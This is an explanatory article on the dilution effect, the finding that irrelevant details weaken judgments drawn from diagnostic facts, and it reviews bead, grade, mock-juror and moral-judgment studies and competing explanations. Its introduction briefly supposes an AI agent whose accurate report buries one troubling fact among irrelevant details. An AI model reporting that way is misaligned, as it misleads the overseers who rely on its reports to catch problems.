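# The dilution effect: how irrelevant information weakens judgments from diagnostic facts

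## What is the dilution effect?

The dilution effect is the tendency to draw a weaker conclusion from an informative fact when it is presented with irrelevant details. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first with coloured beads and short descriptions of strangers, and later in legal reasoning and accounting audits. The effect matters wherever one party decides what goes into a report and another acts on it. For example, an AI agent's account of its own work can be entirely accurate and still place one troubling fact among dozens of irrelevant details. If those details weaken the reader's response, checking the account for errors will not help.

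In the standard example, people predict a student's grades. Those told only that Robert studies three hours a week expect poor grades, while those also told that he is cheerful and plays tennis a few times a month expect grades that are still poor but closer to average. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, put this case to undergraduates, along with a version in which Robert studied 31 hours a week, using a design from experiments published by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley in 1981. They told participants that the average grade at Berkeley was about 3.0 and measured how far each prediction lay from that average. Among participants who did not expect to justify their answers, the mean distance was 0.575 grade points with the study hours alone and 0.315 with the irrelevant details added. A judgment's distance from the neutral or average answer is called its extremity, and researchers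 usually measure dilution as a loss of extremity.

Comparing the two versions of Robert helps rule out the explanation that people took cheerfulness and tennis as signs of a good student. If they had, the details should have raised the forecast for both Roberts, but predictions moved toward the average from both above and below. Still, the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the effect than as proof of it. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade experiment with 796 participants and a preregistered plan, and did not find the effect.

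### The likelihood ratio

We can call the shift in Robert's forecast a mistake only if we have a standard for how far a piece of information should move a judgment. The usual standard is Bayesian inference. In *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom call it normative, meaning that it prescribes how people should evaluate hypotheses, whether or not they do.

The central quantity is the likelihood ratio. Take two possible answers to a question, and ask how probable a piece of evidence would be if one answer were true and how probable it would be if the other were. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Information is diagnostic when the ratio differs from 1, and nondiagnostic when the ratio equals 1, that is, when the evidence is just as likely under either answer. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

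odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, describe an athlete who takes a drug test before a race. The result bears on whether the athlete should compete, but the colour of the trousers the athlete wore to the test does not. To apply the rule with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the athlete dopes are 1 to 10 before the test, and that 90% of athletes who dope test positive, as do 3% of those who don't. A positive result then has a ratio of 30, so the odds become 3 to 1. If dopers and clean athletes wear blue trousers equally often, learning that the trousers were blue has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 3 to 1.

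When several pieces of evidence are independent, the odds after one piece become the starting odds for the next. Lopes (1981) points out in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* that neutral information has a likelihood ratio of one by definition, so the judgment after it should be numerically identical to the judgment before it. Each nondiagnostic detail multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay the same even if most of a report is irrelevant.

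A change in either direction breaks the rule, but only a change toward neutral counts as dilution. *Expectation Formation Under Uninformative Signals* (Kieren and Weber, 2025) describes a different error, in which people grew more optimistic after pleasant uninformative signals and more pessimistic after unpleasant ones. Some researchers apply the term "dilution" to weak evidence as well as worthless evidence. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bank robbery trial. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob the bank. Another saw the robber poorly and can say only that he was a man of Smith's height and race. The poor sighting has a ratio above 1, since it fits Smith and excludes many other people, so it should raise belief in his guilt at least a little, but judgments of guilt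 usually fall after people hear it.

### Two boxes of beads

Judgments about beads drawn from a box have a clear right answer, unlike judgments about grades or trials. In *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013) describe a bead experiment published by the psychologist James Shanteau in 1975 as one of the clearest demonstrations of dilution. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, replacing each bead before drawing the next. Participants did not know which box it was, and after every second bead they estimated the probability that it was A. In one condition the beads came out white, white, white, red, white, red.

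If the boxes start out equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Box A produces two white beads with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and box B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The likelihood ratio is 0.49 / 0.09, or about 5.4, which makes the odds 5.4 to 1 and the probability of box A 84.5%. The next two beads are a white and a red. Both boxes produce that pair with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same holds for the last pair, so the correct answer stays at 84.5%.

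| Beads seen | White minus red | Share of white | Correct probability of box A | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 2 | 100% | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| WWWR | 2 | 75% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | 2 | 67% | 84.5% | 60.6% |

The correct probability depends only on the surplus of white beads over red, which is two in every row. The share of white beads falls from row to row, and the judgments fell with it. Lopes notes that people's ratings in such tasks often look more like estimates of a proportion than Bayesian inferences, and she takes the drift toward neutral as a sign that people average the strength of the items they have seen.

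The last column shows two separate errors. The first is what psychologists call conservatism, the tendency to update in the right direction but not far enough. The opening judgment of 69.3% is already 15 points too low, before anyone has seen an irrelevant bead. Lopes lists three explanations: people may underrate how much a sample tells them, combine several samples badly, or avoid the ends of the scale. The second error is dilution, the later fall from 69.3% to 60.6%. The judgment began 19.3 points above the neutral point of 50% and ended 10.6 points above it, so two pairs of beads with no evidential value reduced its extremity by almost half.

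Conservatism alone does not produce that fall. Someone who underrates every bead equally will still find that a white and a red cancel out, and someone who dislikes extreme numbers has no reason to lower an estimate as moderate as 69%. Combining the evidence badly could explain both errors, which is why Lopes thought they were related.

The bead experiment has a weakness. Each added pair is nondiagnostic as a whole, but it consists of two informative beads that cancel out. Participants who gave extra weight to the most recent bead, which was red both times, would also have drifted downward, even if worthless information does not generally weaken the effect of good information. Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, found a similar problem in experiments with samples of machine parts, and had to set aside 22 of 80 participants because their final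 ratings significantly reflected only the second of the two samples they saw. A cleaner test would use a single item that is worthless in itself.

### How an experimenter knows that a detail is irrelevant

Nobody can compute a likelihood ratio for a detail such as Robert's tennis from the description of the task, so experimenters have asked a separate group of people to rate such details. Tetlock and Boettger had 45 students rate 50 items about a student and 54 items for a second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. Each rater marked an item as pointing one way, pointing the other way, or having no value for the prediction. An item could serve as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters marked it as having no value. Items that seem worthless singly might be informative together, so 15 more people judged the chosen items as a set, and they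 still found them worthless. An item might also suggest an average person, which would justify a shift toward the average, so another 40 people were given the option of labeling items "diagnostic of the mean". Most of them did not apply that label to the nondiagnostic items, though they readily used it for other items.

Even this careful work measures only opinions about relevance, and raters who judge an item in the abstract may miss how it changes a particular description. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the supposedly nondiagnostic items in the original experiments made the person seem less typical of the category on which the prediction was based. For example, a cheerful tennis player may seem less like the typical idle student, in which case the detail changes the evidence. A detail that is irrelevant to one question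 may also be useful for many others. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) asked people whether they would vote for a political candidate. They found that nondiagnostic details weakened the link between people's voting intentions and their attitudes to the candidate's party, and did so more when the details were of a kind that helps with many other judgments.

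Participants know that an experimenter chose the details, and Madsen and colleagues note that this may prompt them to look for a meaning. In ordinary conversation, people rarely volunteer irrelevant facts. Tetlock and Boettger concede that a good Bayesian might therefore give the details a high prior probability of being relevant, and that dilution could then be reasonable. But in tasks with balls and urns, they call the effect "a clear-cut error".

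The stricter method is to generate the information by a process whose probabilities everyone knows, so that no raters have to judge what is irrelevant. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fooling Yourself*, with 379 participants in a laboratory in Siena. Some participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns. The urns differed in their proportions of two colours but held the same proportion of white balls, so a white ball on its own gave no information about which urn it came from. Others followed a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. In each round, a clue named the guilty suspect with probability 0.45, the innocent one with probability 0.30, and neither with probability 0.25. The experimenters explained these probabilities beforehand. A clue that names a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.5, in favour of that suspect's guilt. A clue that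 names neither has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.25, or 1, whatever it describes, so any revision after such a clue is an error.

They also drew the signals at random. In earlier urn experiments, the experimenter had usually picked the sequence in advance, so what participants saw did not strictly depend on the stated contents of the urns. The results of those earlier experiments also conflict. Albertazzi and colleagues report that Troutman and Shanteau found a shift toward 50% after neutral samples in 1977, while LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people who revised their beliefs step by step largely ignored neutral evidence.

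A known process also supplies the right answer for both judgments, with and without the extra material. A gap between the two shows only that at least one is wrong. In Shanteau's experiment, the judgment from two white beads was already too low, and the added beads moved it further from the correct value. But Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the usual gap in five experiments and traced it to errors in judging the diagnostic evidence alone. Their participants combined diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence fairly accurately. Without the correct values, that result would have looked like ordinary dilution.

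The method cannot guarantee that participants will see a worthless signal as irrelevant. Albertazzi and colleagues state that nondiagnosticity is a property of the process that generates the signals, and participants may perceive them differently. The method is also somewhat unrealistic, since few reports outside a laboratory come with stated probabilities. Pretested descriptions are more like the material people usually read, but they provide a less certain standard for what counts as nondiagnostic.

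### Missing a fact, overload and dilution

In dilution, a reader finds a fact, understands it and has room to think about it, but gives it less weight because irrelevant information appears with it. Extra material can also weaken a fact's influence in other ways, and everyday complaints about long reports tend not to distinguish between them. The reader may stop at page 10 and never reach a fact on page 40. Or the reader may suffer from information overload, in which having more information than a person can process makes decisions slower or worse. Researchers have studied overload mainly in managers and other professionals.

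The experiments show that dilution is different from overlooking information, being overloaded by it or forgetting it, which is why it needs its own name. Tetlock and Boettger gave participants a few short sentences about Robert and five minutes to think about them. With so little to read and so much time, nobody could have overlooked the three hours of study or been overloaded by the remarks about tennis and dating. In every round of the Siena experiment, the screen showed participants all the signals they had received so far, so a forgotten clue cannot explain a change in belief either.

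Outside the laboratory the three are harder to tell apart, since any of them could explain why a manager reads a long report and fails to act. One way to find out is to ask the manager afterwards what the report contained. A manager who can't state the crucial fact either missed it or lost track of it among the other material, but if the manager states it correctly and would have acted on it had it come alone, dilution may be the cause.

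## How strong is the evidence that irrelevant details weaken judgments?

Interviewing the manager is worthwhile only if dilution is common enough to suspect, and researchers disagree about whether it is. In 2015, Hotaling and colleagues called dilution a robust phenomenon that others had replicated in numerous studies of judgment. In 2022, after testing 796 people, Highhouse and colleagues concluded that it "is not as robust as has been claimed". Each side has supporting experiments, which differ in ways that may explain part of the disagreement.

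### The founding studies

Troutman and Shanteau published their experiments on nondiagnostic samples in 1977, two years after Shanteau's experiment with the two boxes of beads. Participants were told what each urn contained and revised a probability as they saw more samples. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, samples that favoured neither urn shifted judgments toward 0.5.

This is good evidence because the correct response is beyond dispute for anyone who believes the draws are random. But Troutman and Shanteau chose the sequences themselves, and participants who suspected this had some reason to treat a neutral sample as informative.

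In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley studied the question with judgments about people instead of urns, and named the effect. In one task, participants predicted how strong an electric shock a student would tolerate. Those who knew only the student's subject expected an engineering student to withstand more than a music student. According to Fein and Hilton, that difference shrank significantly when participants also learned something useless about the student, such as that he was Catholic. In the grades task, people moderated their forecasts, "sometimes dramatically" in the words of Tetlock and Boettger, when they learned details such as how many plants the student kept.

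The researchers relied on raters to choose the useless details, as Tetlock and Boettger later did. Zukier found dilution again in his own 1982 paper, and he also checked that the chosen details seemed worthless as a set. Both papers explained that people judge by resemblance, and an idle student who also plays tennis and keeps plants looks less like their idea of a student with bad grades.

These early experiments showed that people are inconsistent, because their answers change when irrelevant details are present, but not that the details make their answers worse. In the shock task, nobody knew how much engineering and music students differ in their tolerance of shocks, and they may well not differ at all. If so, the participants who heard about the student's religion made better predictions, because the irrelevant detail weakened a stereotype that deserved little weight. The same could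 be true of grades, since hours of study predict them imperfectly and a forecast close to the average is often safer.

A second limit is that the early studies were not fully independent. Zukier co-wrote both of the early papers on people, and Tetlock and Boettger, who confirmed the effect in 1989, preferred items from those papers when several candidates were about equally good. That was sensible if the aim was to build on earlier work, but it means that several of the early successes may rest on a small set of sentences about cheerfulness, tennis and house plants. If some peculiarity of those sentences produced the effect, each study that reused them would have looked like a successful replication.

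### Mock jurors

Trials are a harder test of the dilution effect because jurors usually hear much more than one diagnostic fact. Researchers gave mock jurors a criminal case and positive, negative or neutral information about the defendant's character, then asked them to judge guilt on a scale without a midpoint. The character information changed how the jurors felt about the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. The case contained more diagnostic evidence than dilution experiments usually supply, so the researchers varied the amount in a second experiment. Dilution appeared only among jurors who received little diagnostic evidence.

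That pattern makes sense if people average what they hear. Four irrelevant remarks would change the average a lot when there is only one piece of real evidence, but very little when there are forty. The pattern also suggests that findings about Robert, whose description included a single useful fact, will overstate the effect in cases with many useful facts.

Madsen and colleagues ran another mock trial online in 2017, using a shortened version of a real case from Paris. Siem was accused of assaulting Tommy, who fell and died. Participants read the background and stated how likely it was that Siem had committed the assault. Everyone then read that Siem had quarrelled with Tommy about drugs and repeatedly threatened him. Half of them also read that Siem walked with long strides and liked funny, brightly coloured clothes. Some participants read the statements as witness testimony, with a reliable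 witness describing the threats and an unreliable one describing the clothes. Others read them without a named source. The researchers excluded 15 people who had finished in under two minutes, which left 185.

| What participants read | People | Belief in guilt before (0–100) | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, no named source | 43 | 60.67 | 69.93 | +9.26 |
| Threats and clothes, no named source | 49 | 64.36 | 69.18 | +4.82 |
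| Threats, from a witness | 46 | 58.97 | 66.32 | +7.35 |
| Threats and clothes, from witnesses | 47 | 62.68 | 61.29 | −1.39 |

On average, the threats raised belief in Siem's guilt by 8.3 points when presented alone and by 1.8 points with the irrelevant statement about clothes. Madsen and colleagues found that adding the statement had a significant effect (p = 0.019) and reported a successful replication.

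The columns for belief before and after make the result look less secure. In the two groups without a named source, final beliefs were nearly the same, at 69.93 and 69.18. The group that read about the clothes changed less mainly because it had started higher, which was due to chance, since nobody had yet read about threats or clothes. Across all four groups, the gap in change is 6.5 points, of which about 3.8 come from the starting beliefs and only 2.7 from the final ones. Measuring the change is useful because it allows for initial differences between groups, but subtracting the whole of a chance difference usually overcorrects for it. A fair estimate of the dilution is between 2.7 and 6.5 points on the 100-point scale.

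Their follow-up study had 100 participants, who estimated how a jury would react to the threats alone and then to the threats together with the clothes. When a reliable witness reported the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, adding the clothes lowered the estimate from 71.6 to 63.8. When the unreliable witness reported the threats and the reliable one described the clothes, adding the clothes made no significant difference. But this second condition is a poor test of dilution, because the threats had already lowered the estimate of guilt from 64.2 to 56.1 and so had produced no belief in Siem's guilt for the clothes to weaken.

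### Moral character

The largest body of recent evidence for dilution concerns moral judgment. In *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025), McHugh and Igou report four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged people described as having behaved badly or well. When the descriptions included nondiagnostic information, participants judged those who had behaved badly less harshly and those who had behaved well less favourably.

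As with the two versions of Robert, it matters that the effect appeared in both directions. Everyday details might humanise a wrongdoer and make readers more lenient, but leniency would not lower their opinion of a good person. McHugh and Igou tested humanisation as an explanation and rejected it. They also found that the effect was more robust for bad actors than for good ones, which gives no support to the idea that a damaging fact can be too striking to dilute.

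The results for moral evaluations are harder to interpret than those for predictions. A forecast of Robert's grade can be checked against the grade he receives, but no later event settles how bad a person is. Someone asked to evaluate a man's character may also reasonably take the question to be about the whole man, which would make his ordinary habits relevant. The studies are therefore strong evidence that irrelevant details temper moral judgments of people, but weaker evidence that this tempering is an error.

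A recent experiment with coloured pixels avoids that difficulty. Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, asked people whether a flickering grid held more blue or more orange pixels, and added white pixels that had no bearing on the answer. The more white pixels they added, the less confident and accurate the participants became. This is a related effect more than a replication of the dilution effect, since participants had only seconds to respond and the white pixels may have made the coloured ones harder to compare.

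### The large study that found no dilution

Highhouse and colleagues returned to the task that had made the dilution effect known and found no evidence of dilution. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works. They also used stimulus sampling, a range of materials, so that the result would not depend on one particular description.

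How much does a null result of this kind rule out? Suppose that half of the 796 participants saw the irrelevant details and half did not. Statisticians express the gap between two such groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. The standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is then

√(1/398 + 1/398) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

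By convention, a gap is statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The gap in this study was not significant, so it must have been smaller than about 0.14 standard deviations. The true effect could be somewhat larger than the observed one, and allowing two more standard errors for that gives an upper limit of about 0.28. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium, so the result is consistent with a small dilution effect in grade predictions, but hardly with a medium or large one.

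In grade points, the limit of 0.28 standard deviations depends on how much people's forecasts vary. If the standard deviation were half a grade point, a figure chosen only for illustration, the limit would be 0.14 grade points. Tetlock and Boettger measured a loss of 0.26 points, nearly twice as much, among participants who did not have to justify their answers.

Highhouse and colleagues publish on personnel selection, where the worry was that irrelevant details in an application would weaken an employer's response to a candidate's real strengths and weaknesses. They describe their conditions as optimal for finding the effect and say its implications for selection remain unclear. Although one failure in a single task can't overturn decades of findings about beads, jurors and moral character, this failure matters because it involved the standard example of the effect and the test best equipped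 to detect it.

### When people ignored neutral evidence

In 2004, LaBella and Koehler reported a result that does not fit the dilution effect. They used urns, as Troutman and Shanteau had, so it was clear which evidence was relevant. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, LaBella and Koehler's participants largely ignored neutral evidence when they revised their beliefs one step at a time.

Other researchers have nonetheless cited LaBella and Koehler's paper as a replication of the dilution effect. Both descriptions could be correct if the effect was absent in the step-by-step procedure but appeared in another, presumably one in which participants judged all the evidence at once. If so, the paper suggests when dilution occurs more than it refutes the effect.

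Their null result also concerns evidence that is neutral in itself, whereas Shanteau's 1975 experiment used pairs of beads that cancelled each other out. Both findings could therefore be genuine if people are quite good at disregarding items that carry no information at all.

### Small samples

When old positive results conflict with a large new null result, the most obvious possible explanation is sample size. Tetlock and Boettger assigned 10 people to each condition, so their comparison of unaccountable participants with and without the irrelevant details, pooled over the two versions of Robert, has 20 people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.32 standard deviations, more than four times that in the study by Highhouse and colleagues.

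Experiments with groups that small rarely detect a small effect, and they exaggerate it when they do. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people in each group would find a significant effect in the right direction only about one time in eleven. The difference between the groups would have to exceed roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so any such finding would overstate the true effect at least threefold. If journals publish the significant results and researchers file away the rest, the literature will be full of large effects even where the true effect is small.

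This could account for much of the difference between the early grade experiments and the later one. But McHugh and Igou found dilution in studies that averaged more than 600 participants, so small samples cannot explain the whole effect.

### The choice of details

Some irrelevant details weaken judgments more than others. Fein and Hilton's later paper summarises a distinction that Hilton and Fein drew in 1989 between pseudorelevant and clearly irrelevant information. Pseudorelevant information has little bearing on the judgment at hand but helps with many other judgments about people. If someone has to judge how health-conscious a stranger is, the stranger's relationship with his parents is pseudorelevant. Clearly irrelevant information, such as the fact that he bought a notebook before his first class, is useless for this judgment and nearly every other. In three studies, pseudorelevant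 details consistently diluted the effect of a stereotype, while clearly irrelevant details diluted it very little.

The distinction fits several of the results. The neutral colour of a ball is clearly irrelevant, so LaBella and Koehler's participants may have found it easy to disregard. The mock trial used character information, which people often rely on to judge strangers, but it still did not dilute judgments when there was plenty of evidence. Both the type of detail and the amount of real evidence seem to matter.

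Pseudorelevance is less helpful in explaining the grade experiment. Cheerfulness is useful to know about a person for many purposes, so it ought to count as pseudorelevant. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) and Highhouse and colleagues (2022) both told participants that the student described himself as cheerful. If that detail diluted predictions in the first study, it should also have done so in the second.

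Differences in stimulus sampling, or which details the experimenters chose, may reconcile the null result with the earlier findings. Peters and Rothbart found that details can create dilution, remove it or reverse it, depending on how typical they are of the kind of person in question. If some details pull a forecast toward the average and others push it away, an experimenter who always uses the same four sentences will get a consistent effect in one direction. The effects of a broad range of sentences may average near zero, even though many of the sentences affect the forecast. If this is what happened, people do respond to irrelevant details, but a detail does not weaken a judgment merely by being irrelevant, and the early experimenters happened to choose details that have a weakening effect.

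### A marked midpoint

Some experimenters may have unintentionally encouraged moderate answers. Tetlock and Boettger told participants to predict the Berkeley average if they felt they had no useful information about Robert. In the companion task about child abuse, they told participants to tick the middle of an 11-point scale in that situation. These instructions are reasonable and give the neutral answer a clear meaning, but participants also learn from them what to do with useless information. Someone who has read one useful sentence and four useless ones may compromise between the answer the useful sentence suggests and the answer the experimenter recommended for useless information.

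The researchers provided no midpoint in the mock-juror experiments. Dilution was absent in the first experiment, as expected if a midpoint were responsible for the effect, but it appeared in the second among jurors with little diagnostic evidence. Madsen and colleagues also did not suggest a neutral answer, and used a sliding scale whose ends stood for complete certainty. A marked midpoint may therefore enlarge the effect, but dilution can occur without one.

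Even on an unmarked scale, answers can drift toward the middle if the ends are close. Suppose someone's considered answer is 10 on a scale from 1 to 11, and irrelevant details make the answer more erratic, so that it would be equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. Because the scale stops at 11, any 12 becomes an 11. The average falls from 10 to 9.8, even though this person has no tendency to weaken the conclusion.

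Fein and Hilton raise the related possibility that people interpret a useless detail differently, some favourably and some unfavourably. If the group's views were extreme at first, these differences can pull the average toward the middle and look like moderation. When an experiment reports only averages, readers cannot tell whether each person became a little more cautious or the group became more erratic.

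### All at once or in sequence

The order of presentation probably matters. Someone who writes down 70% before seeing an irrelevant item can keep that answer, whereas someone who sees everything together has no earlier answer to keep and must form a single judgment from all the information.

Luan, Schooler and Tan (2020), in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, tested this with diamonds whose weight in carats correlated strongly with price (0.83), while colour on its own hardly did (0.01). They split 192 students into three groups and measured how closely each student's estimates correlated with the true prices over 100 diamonds. One group saw weight and colour together. Another saw the weight, made an estimate, then saw the colour and revised it. The third did the same with the colour first. Students who saw the weight first did better than those who saw both at once,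 by about 0.06 in the correlation (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.108), but those who saw the colour first did not.

Luan and colleagues take this as a sign of dilution, and suggest that seeing the strong cue alone helps protect its influence. The evidence is indirect, because they measured accuracy rather than extremity. Colour is also somewhat informative, since better colour goes with a higher price among diamonds of the same weight. Its overall correlation with price is weak partly because heavier stones tend to have poorer colour. A sequential procedure also improved estimates of cars' fuel economy, where the two cues were about equally informative and dilution should not arise. Breaking a judgment into steps seems to help people generally, and protection from dilution may be only part of the benefit.

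Asking for judgments in sequence cannot alone explain why urn experiments conflict. Troutman and Shanteau asked for step-by-step judgments, as did LaBella and Koehler, but the two pairs got opposite results. Albertazzi and colleagues used random draws and asked for a new judgment after each one, and many of their participants revised their beliefs after a ball that carried no information. A sequential procedure therefore doesn't reliably protect people from dilution, if it protects them at all.

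The conflicting results may also come from how people judge the diagnostic evidence alone, which is where Sanborn and colleagues located the error. If people overrate a fact presented by itself, adding any other information may move them toward a more sensible answer, which the experimenter records as dilution. This correction can't happen when people already judge the fact about right. Two experimenters could therefore use the same irrelevant details and get opposite results because only one chose a fact that people tend to overrate.

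### How large is the effect, and how dependable?

In two of the older experiments, irrelevant information moved judgments 45% of the way back to the neutral point. This happened in Shanteau's bead task and among Tetlock and Boettger's participants who were not held accountable. The match isn't good evidence that 45% is a constant of human judgment, because Shanteau's beads were pairs that cancelled each other out and Tetlock and Boettger's groups were very small.

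Results from larger and later samples are less uniform. In the Paris case, the diagnostic evidence alone raised belief by only 8.3 points, and the extra statement reduced that gain by between 2.7 and 6.5 points, or from a third to more than three quarters of it. That range is too wide to be of much use. In the grade experiment with 796 people, the loss was indistinguishable from zero. For moral character, four studies support the direction of the effect well, and the support is stronger for judgments of bad actors.

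Averaging these results into a single percentage would hide the variation that matters most. Irrelevant details weakened the mock jurors' judgments when they had little real evidence, but not when they had more, so a damaging fact is probably more easily diluted when it stands alone than when it has plenty of support. Personal information about an individual also dilutes judgments more than trivia does. Yet the grade experiment combined a lone fact with personal information, in a sample large enough to detect even a small effect, and Highhouse and colleagues still found no dilution. Someone who knows that a report contains one important fact and a lot of irrelevant biography therefore has reason to suspect dilution, but not to assume it.

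## Why would a detail known to be irrelevant change a judgment?

Researchers disagree about what causes dilution, which makes it harder to predict when it will occur. If people average everything they read, almost any irrelevant detail will weaken a judgment. If they compare a person with a stereotype, only details that make the person seem less like the stereotype will weaken it. If they assume that whoever mentioned a detail had a reason to, the effect should disappear once they learn that there was no reason. More than one explanation may be right, since the cause could differ between tasks.

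### Averaging

The simplest explanation is that people average evidence when they should be adding it up. Suppose each item suggests some answer, s, and the reader gives that item some weight, w. The averaging model is then

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If people average the evidence, an irrelevant detail counts as neutral evidence and moves their judgment toward neutral unless they give it zero weight. Under Bayes' rule, two independent facts that each favour guilt make guilt more likely than either does alone, whereas averaging two equally strong facts gives a judgment no stronger than one of them would.

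Shanteau's bead experiment fits this model well. A single white bead makes box A 70% likely and a single red bead makes it 30% likely, so those are the values to average.

| Beads seen | Correct answer | Plain average | Average with extra weight on the first pair | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 84.5% | 70% | 69.3% (fitted) | 69.3% |
| WWWR | 84.5% | 60% | 64.0% (fitted) | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | 84.5% | 57% | 61.0% | 60.6% |

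The plain average, which weights every bead equally, nearly matches the first judgment but then falls faster than the later judgments do. The fit improves if the opening pair of white beads counts about 2.6 times as much as each mixed pair that follows. This weight, estimated from the first two judgments, predicts the third to within half a point. Three judgments are too few to establish a model, but averaging accounts for both errors, the low opening judgment and the later fall.

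People may give weight to an item they know is worthless because they make a separate prediction from each item and then average the predictions. Asked to predict Robert's grades from his tennis alone, a sensible person would name the average grade, because tennis is no help. The mistake is to give that prediction the same weight as the one from his study hours, when it reflects only a lack of information.

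But the formula does not predict who will make this mistake. LaBella and Koehler's participants largely ignored neutral samples, and the formula fits their judgments if neutral samples have a weight of zero. Because the formula can fit both dilution and its absence, it needs to be combined with an account of what sets the weights.

### Two halves of a face

Attention may set them. Hotaling and colleagues developed this idea in an experiment on recognising faces, which people normally do quickly and well. They blended photographs of two men, introduced as the heads of the Jones and Smith families, and asked 19 students which family each blended face belonged to. They blended the top and bottom halves separately, so one half could be 94% Jones and the other only 66%. They adjusted the blends to each student's ability so that each half gave weak, medium or strong evidence. In some trials the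 two halves formed a normal face, in others one half was shifted 60 pixels to the side, and in others the student saw only one half.

The researchers then compared each student's accuracy on whole faces with their accuracy on the stronger half alone. When both halves pointed to the same family, the weaker half should have helped. Accuracy was on average 1.4 percentage points higher for normal faces than for the stronger half alone, but 1.9 points lower for split faces. The loss was clearest when a split face paired a strong half with a weak one (p = 0.02).

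Neither averaging nor Bayesian addition can explain all of these results. Suppose a weak half of a face points the right way 55% of the time and a strong half 75% of the time. Averaging gives 65%, which is worse than the strong half alone. Bayesian addition multiplies the odds, giving 1.22 × 3 = 3.67 to 1, or 79%, which is better. Averaging can never beat the stronger half, so it cannot explain why students did better on normal faces made of two weak halves than on either half by itself (p = 0.005). Bayesian addition cannot explain the losses on split faces, because it never does worse than the stronger half.

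Hotaling and colleagues therefore proposed that viewers mix averaging with correct combination. In their model, a viewer takes in evidence one step at a time until there is enough to choose a family. At each step the viewer looks at the top half, the bottom half or the whole face. Looking at the whole face combines the halves correctly, while switching between halves amounts to averaging them. The model fitted best with viewers looking at the whole face in about 30% of steps for normal faces and none for split faces.

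If this is right, an item's weight is the share of attention it receives. A detail could then affect the judgment of a reader who knows it is worthless, because the reader keeps returning to it, and while they do, the important fact is not adding to the case.

The evidence for this is thin. The sample was small, the losses averaged under two points, and the researchers chose to compare strong and weak halves after seeing the data. A weak half-face is also real evidence, so this is dilution only in the broader sense of the term. Hotaling and colleagues had reported a larger overall loss in 2013, apparently from the same students, but they included upside-down faces and treated nearly 6,800 responses as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Turning the faces upside down made no difference to dilution, although the researchers had expected it to increase the effect by interfering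 with the automatic processing of faces.

The measure is also slightly biased. The researchers treated whichever half a student did better on as the "stronger" one, and some of those better scores were luck, so the standard for the whole face was a little too high. The bias should be greatest when the halves are nearly equal and smallest when one is strong and the other weak, so it is unlikely to explain the clearest loss.

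### Resemblance to a stereotype

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained dilution by resemblance. Tetlock and Boettger set out the reasoning using Amos Tversky's 1977 account of similarity, in which shared features make two things seem more alike and features that only one of them has make them seem less alike. A student who studies three hours a week shares an important feature with most people's image of a failing student. Tennis, honesty and a two-month relationship are not part of that image, so each makes Robert a poorer match. They are not part of the image of a top student either, so the same details also lower the forecast for the Robert who studies 31 hours.

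On this account, whether irrelevant details fit the stereotype matters more than how many there are. A detail that fits should leave a prediction unchanged or even strengthen it, as Peters and Rothbart found in two experiments. Averaging cannot produce that pattern, because a neutral item can only move an average toward neutral.

Fein and Hilton use an example to distinguish judging by resemblance from reasoning from evidence. Suppose you think well of doctors and picture a typical one as white-haired and of average height. If you learn that a particular doctor went to a second-rate medical school, he becomes less typical, but you also have a reason to doubt his competence. If you learn instead that he is unusually tall and completely bald, he only becomes less typical. Someone who reasons from evidence should be no less willing to consult him, while someone who judges by resemblance will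 rely less on their good opinion of doctors in general.

They also measured the resemblance that earlier researchers had only assumed. In their experiment on political candidates, details that are useful for many judgments about people made a candidate seem less representative of his party than trivial details did. The more a detail had this effect, the less people's voting intentions followed their attitude to the party. This correlation supports the explanation, but the causation could run the other way. People who had already decided against voting for their own party's candidate might have called him unrepresentative to justify it.

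Typicality can also be evidence. If the most typical engineering students really do tolerate the strongest shocks, it is reasonable to expect a student who seems untypical to tolerate only weaker ones. Some results that look like judgment by resemblance may therefore be ordinary inference from information that the raters wrongly classed as irrelevant.

Resemblance also doesn't explain the bead results well. Three white beads out of four is closer to box A's 70% than two out of two, and four out of six is closer still. If participants had judged by resemblance, they should have become increasingly confident that Shanteau's samples came from box A, but they became less confident. Stereotypes probably explain dilution in judgments about people better than they explain dilution in general.

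### Filling in what is missing

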